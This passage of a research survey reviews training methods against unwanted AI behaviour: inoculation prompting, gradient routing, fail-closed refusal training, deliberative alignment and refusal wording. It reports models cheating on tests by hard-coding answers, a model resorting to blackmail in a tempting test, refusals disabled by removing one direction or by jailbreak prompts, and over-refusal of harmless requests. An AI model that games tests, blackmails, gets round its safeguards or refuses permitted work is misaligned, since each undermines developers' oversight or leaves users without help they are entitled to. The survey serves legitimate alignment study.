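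Developers can also reintroduce a behaviour by reusing a model's own output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case, which is harmless. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a goblin was nearly 80 times as likely to appear in a Nerdy answer as in any other. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage a playful style favoured answers that mentioned creatures.

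The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of creatures became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. The habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt within the same training run, before any data was reused.

Some of the model's answers then became SFT examples, so a later model could also learn the habit by imitation, without the reward that had created it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

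OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid creature words.

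This history doesn't establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with the same rewards but without those answers, and it reports no such test. Either way, a developer who ends the reward or adds a penalty changes the current model but leaves its old answers in the data. A word search can find the answers that mention goblins, but a filter for flattery or subtle cheating would have to recognise the behaviour itself, because no particular word gives it away.

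## Do some ways of forbidding a behaviour work better than others?

Filters and penalties can act only on behaviour that developers can detect. When developers can't reliably find the cheating or flattery in a training set, they can keep the examples and try to control what the model learns from them. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then leaving the request out when people use the model.

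### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

SFT makes each example answer more likely, and it changes the model more when the answer was unlikely to begin with. Treat an answer as a single choice that the model makes with probability $p$. The training loss is

$$L = -\ln p$$

and the push on the model's score for that answer is proportional to $1 - p$. Suppose the example answer overwrites the tests, which the coding model would do 1% of the time after an ordinary prompt. The loss is 4.6 and the push is 0.99. If the prompt asks for cheating and the model would then cheat 60% of the time, the loss is 0.5 and the push is 0.4. The request already accounts for much of the cheating, so training does less to make it a general habit.

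Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same name. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that passed this test and failed on other inputs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than after training with ordinary prompts. With two of the four prompts tested, it also solved more than before training, probably because the bad examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

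The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing prompts before training and choosing the one that best draws out the behaviour. In four settings, how strongly a prompt drew out the behaviour correlated with how well it worked in training (0.57 to 0.90). But none of the prompts drew any cheating out of the small Qwen model, so the test couldn't help choose between them.

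*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, perhaps because safety training had taught the models to refuse. Its alternative is a small set of extra weights that already produces the behaviour. Developers attach these weights during training and remove them afterwards.

The other group studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" above every training example. The model still learned to write insecure code, but most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared. A prompt that described the flaw in the code also worked, but a very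 similar prompt that didn't mention the flaw did not.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found a similar result in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger effect than placebo prompts had.

However, a model sometimes has to learn a new behaviour as well as stop an old one. A sycophantic model, for example, has to learn to correct the user, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely taught this on a set of arithmetic problems.

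### Does inoculation only hide the behaviour?

All these tests measured the model's behaviour without the training prompt. A model that had learned to misbehave only when given that prompt would pass them. An experiment in August 2026 looked for this inside copies of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice. The copies differed only in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) used in training. The table shows how often each copy gave misaligned answers to 41 non-medical questions asked without that prompt.

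| System prompt in training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| Neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% |
| 2,500 rewordings of the "evil" prompt | 16.7% |
| Original model, without the medical training | 3.7% |

Meaningless prompts therefore achieved a good part of the effect, perhaps because the model ties what it learns to whatever prompt was present. This result is hard to explain if inoculation works only by accounting for the bad answers, since a fact about mosquitoes doesn't account for them.

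The internal measure was a direction in the activations that separates the misaligned model from the original. Removing this direction cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, so it affected behaviour. After adjusting for how much each prompt had reduced misaligned answers, the measure did not differ between prompts with a relevant meaning and those without. When the researcher restored the training prompts, the activations of all three inoculated models moved about halfway back towards those of the misaligned model.

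Much of the direction behind this measure must reflect medical training in general, because a harmless model trained on *correct* medical advice had moved 61% of the way from the original model towards the misaligned one. The behaviour on medical questions is easier to interpret. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the bad advice. The model trained without a prompt scored 0.765. The model trained with the "evil" prompt scored 0.048 without it and 0.787 with it, so it had fully learned the bad advice but gave it only when the prompt was present.

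Restoring a prompt can also give the false impression that hidden misalignment has returned. On a smaller set of questions, the "evil" prompt raised the inoculated model's misaligned answers from zero to 36.8%, but it produced 39.7% in the original model, so inoculation had not made the model any more dangerous. The mosquito sentence did create a new trigger in the model trained on neutral facts, raising misaligned answers from 0.4% to 22.6%, compared with 0.2% in the original model. Four other true statements that the model had never seen in training had about the same effect. This is a practical problem because companies fill system prompts with facts such as today's date.

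On this evidence a developer should use the honest description of the bad behaviour, although a wider range of prompts may sometimes trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "evil" prompt. Some harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant", then drew misaligned answers from the trained model but not from the original. The August experiment tried only a few other prompts on its "evil" model and used a different model and dataset, so the two results don't contradict each other.

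In another of their experiments, the training data included 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a certain format. Other models were trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, seven of ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers. The rate was close to 100% when the prompt was present, and telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often set off the behaviour too. After training with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts set it off.

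Inoculation isn't the only method that leads to this context-bound compliance. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its production models with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers. Afterwards, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the original prompt, and none were under similar or opposite prompts. Training on another model's answers had resulted in 21.6% under the original prompt. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

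Researchers have tried to keep the benefit without the triggers. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* covers seven training set-ups, mostly with one run per result. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times often helped the model keep the skills it was supposed to learn, but usually also led to more of the unwanted behaviour. This fits the 16.7% for the reworded prompt in August. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead pairs a set of clean examples with prompts that don't ask for bad behaviour, and uses the inoculation prompt only for the rest. The clean examples teach the model how to behave when nobody requests the bad behaviour, so fewer prompts should trigger it.

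### Storing the bad lesson where developers can delete it

Inoculation links the unwanted behaviour to a prompt. Gradient routing tries to confine it to a part of the network. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two groups of new neurons throughout a model, one permanent and one disposable, and left the original weights alone. Their method has four steps:

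1. The model works on the training problems with both groups switched on. The reward takes no account of the monitor.
2. If the monitor flags an answer, training changes only the disposable neurons. Otherwise it changes both groups.
3. Alongside this, the model practises on problems without loopholes, using only the permanent neurons.
4. At the end, the developers delete the disposable neurons.

A flag never lowers the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding one.

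One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in several ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. Before training, the model cheated on 4.7% of puzzles. Under a penalty, it stopped using the detectable cheat but used another on about 26% of puzzles, up from 1.6% before training. The penalty clearly rerouted the cheating, and changing its size made little difference.

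With gradient routing, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of puzzles during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the disposable neurons, the model cheated by any method on 1.6% of puzzles, and its solve rate on loophole-free puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When they trained without routing and then deleted one group of neurons, the model cheated on roughly 22%.

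The method worked on cheats that the monitor couldn't detect, partly because the model never started using them. A model that already earns full reward from one cheat gains little by finding another. A penalty takes away the reward for the first cheat, which makes other cheats worth finding.

The difference carried over to a new set of programming problems, which tests whether models comply only in the context they were trained in. The penalised models hard-coded the expected answers on 28.8% of these problems, though the rate varied a lot between runs. It was 7.6% after gradient routing and 8.8% for the original model.

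Gradient routing failed in one version of a task where a very small model had to sort numbers. Cheating earned a reward on only half of the lists, but the two halves differed so subtly that the model did not distinguish them and tried to cheat on every list. Training therefore had no honest sorting to reinforce. Deleting the disposable neurons removed the cheat, but the model had not learned to sort. A penalty worked slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more of the lists.

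Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on records of coding agents, half of which showed cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When told to cheat, the model cheated in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated in about 30%. This suggests that the first model's inclination to cheat was unusually weak, though developers may not want a model that ignores such an instruction. Without the instruction, most methods produced too little cheating to compare them, and each was run only once.

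These results probably overstate the advantage of gradient routing over penalties. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, and their monitors in reinforcement learning had simple, fixed blind spots. They did not test language-model judges, which worked well with Wong and colleagues' improved penalties.

### Building more than one refusal mechanism

Disabling a single refusal direction stops many models from refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compare this to a safety system that lets everything through when one part breaks. They train a model to have spare refusal mechanisms.

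First they find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. They remove it from the activations and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. Then they look for the next direction, remove both, and train again, for ten rounds. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

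during training on harmful requests. On harmless requests they leave the activations alone and keep the model's answers close to the original ones.

They tested five models against six kinds of prompt designed to get around refusals. On average, these attacks succeeded about 28% of the time against the original models and 1.6% after the new training. With four other training-based defences, they succeeded 2.1–11.1% of the time. The difference between the new training and the best of these defences was not statistically significant. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B.

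The strongest evidence for spare mechanisms comes from Llama3-8B. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from their main trained model, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version in which each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could keep relying on earlier ones. Removing all ten directions from that version raised harmful answers to 97%. But the last five directions in the main model were hardly active on harmful requests, so that model probably didn't have ten separate mechanisms of the same kind. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught it to refuse in a way that a single direction can't capture.

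These tests cover overgeneralisation and context-bound compliance, with hostile prompts as the new setting. The models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, more than with any of the other defences. But the share of harmless requests with alarming wording that Llama2-7B answered fell from 72% before the training to 46% after it. The training included 200 requests from the same collection as the 50 in that test, which should have made the test easier.

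### Giving reasons as well as rules

Teaching a model the reasons for a ban might help it decide what to refuse in cases its developers never considered. Spare mechanisms don't help with that, though they make a refusal harder to disable. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model first answers requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and reasons about how the policy applies. Developers select good examples, remove the policy from the prompts, and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy, as scored by a judge that is given the policy text.

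Anthropic's case for giving reasons rests on how narrow rules generalise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, discusses a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If a model is trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person, the model may learn to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. That attitude could then affect quite different conversations. Counting refusals might miss this kind of overgeneralisation. Askell and colleagues present this as their current understanding, not as an experimental result.

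Anthropic published more direct evidence in May 2026. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that a model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs in a test designed to tempt it. Training on examples of good responses reduced the rate to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to those responses reduced it to 3%. Training on three million tokens of quite different data, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, helped as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

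That last comparison is relevant to context-bound compliance because the advice looked nothing like the blackmail scenario. Anthropic also warns that some training reduced the misconduct Anthropic measured but did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Such training would make misalignment harder for a developer to detect without reducing it much.

Developers can also teach a model the reasons for its rules before showing it examples. Anthropic describes "model spec midtraining", in which a model is trained on synthetic documents about its rules and the reasons for them. The examples that follow could fit several different rules, and the documents are meant to help the model identify the one its developers intended. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models trained this way followed their values significantly better in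 situations that training had not covered. The effect may be fragile, since Baines and colleagues taught their shipping models in the same way and a small number of contrary examples overturned most of what the models had learned.

There is also a good case for firm rules. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the model's good sense. They favour rules where mistakes would be very costly, where the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. Claude's constitution still contains hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

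Two earlier results support this. Mythos 5 attacked even when it judged that an attack would do harm, but it mostly obeyed a plain instruction not to attack. A model that can reason about the purpose of a rule can also reason its way around it, as Khursheed and colleagues' constitution-trained models did when training rewarded harmful answers. Neither experiment compared the same ban with and without reasons, so they show a weakness of relying on judgement, but not that a bare rule would have held up better in training.

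### Training a model to agree with its own rules

Consistency training is meant to close gaps like the one between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model states rules about its own behaviour, judges check whether its answers fit them, and reinforcement learning rewards agreement. Training can change the answers, the stated rules, or both. The researchers used 756 examples from eight categories of rule, and agreement also improved in two categories that they had left out. This tests for context-bound compliance, but only across subjects.

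A model can describe its own behaviour accurately and still behave badly. One that sometimes flatters users but denies it can become consistent by giving up flattery or by admitting to it. Admitting to it would make the model more honest about itself, but it would still flatter users.

Other kinds of consistency training reward a model for giving the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. That could help with a model like Fable 5.2, which cheated less after reading that its task was part of a benchmark. But a model that cheated equally often in both cases would also be consistent, so developers need a separate reason to expect the training to reduce cheating.

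### Changing the wording of a refusal

A fixed opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" can itself cause overgeneralisation. *Refuse without Refusal* tested this by training models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary examples, changing only the form of the refusals. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered two sets of harmless requests that sounded harmful and two sets of harmful requests.

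| Refusals in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then the reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

The model trained on both stock statements and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and mentioned possible harm or damage, while the model trained only on reasons gave instructions. However, training only on reasons slightly increased harmful answers on one of the two sets, from 2% to 6%. The two models gave harmful answers about equally often on four sets of adversarial requests.

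The researchers then added the stock statement only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model's rate of answering harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. The model had evidently learned to associate the word with refusal, without taking enough account of what the user wanted.

Any repeated opening in the safety examples, not only an apology, seems to teach the model to refuse when it sees an alarming word. When the researchers opened every safety example with "Thank you for asking!" followed by the reason, the model answered 44% of the first harmless set, compared with 71% without the greeting. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%.

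Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma also favour training with reasons, since false refusals almost disappeared when SFT included reasoning about safety. But the model still gave harmful answers to many adversarial requests.

### Which comparisons were evenly matched?

The experiments differ in how well they isolate the method from the model, the data and the amount of training.

| Comparison | Same starting model | Same data | Same training budget |
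|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues, with and without inoculation | Yes | Yes, apart from the prompt | Yes |
| August 2026 experiment, different training prompts | Yes | Yes, apart from the prompt | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues, routing and a penalty on puzzles | Yes | No, routing added loophole-free problems | No, routing added training on those problems |
| Coalson and Hong, five defences | Yes | No | No |
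| Anthropic, with and without deliberation | Yes | Yes, apart from the deliberation | Probably not, since deliberation adds text |
| *Refuse without Refusal*, different forms of refusal | Yes | Yes, apart from the form of the refusal | Same settings, but different answer lengths |

The extra problems don't explain gradient routing's success on the puzzles, because leaving them out hardly changed the result. The mismatch is more serious for fail-closed alignment. Coalson and Hong used publicly released versions of the other defences where they could, and otherwise followed each method's recommended settings. They therefore compared complete methods, so the spare mechanisms may not account for the whole difference.

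Only Ward and colleagues tested a penalty, inoculation and gradient routing side by side. Gradient routing did best when every puzzle allowed cheating. When only half the puzzles allowed it, inoculation matched gradient routing on both cheating and honest performance.
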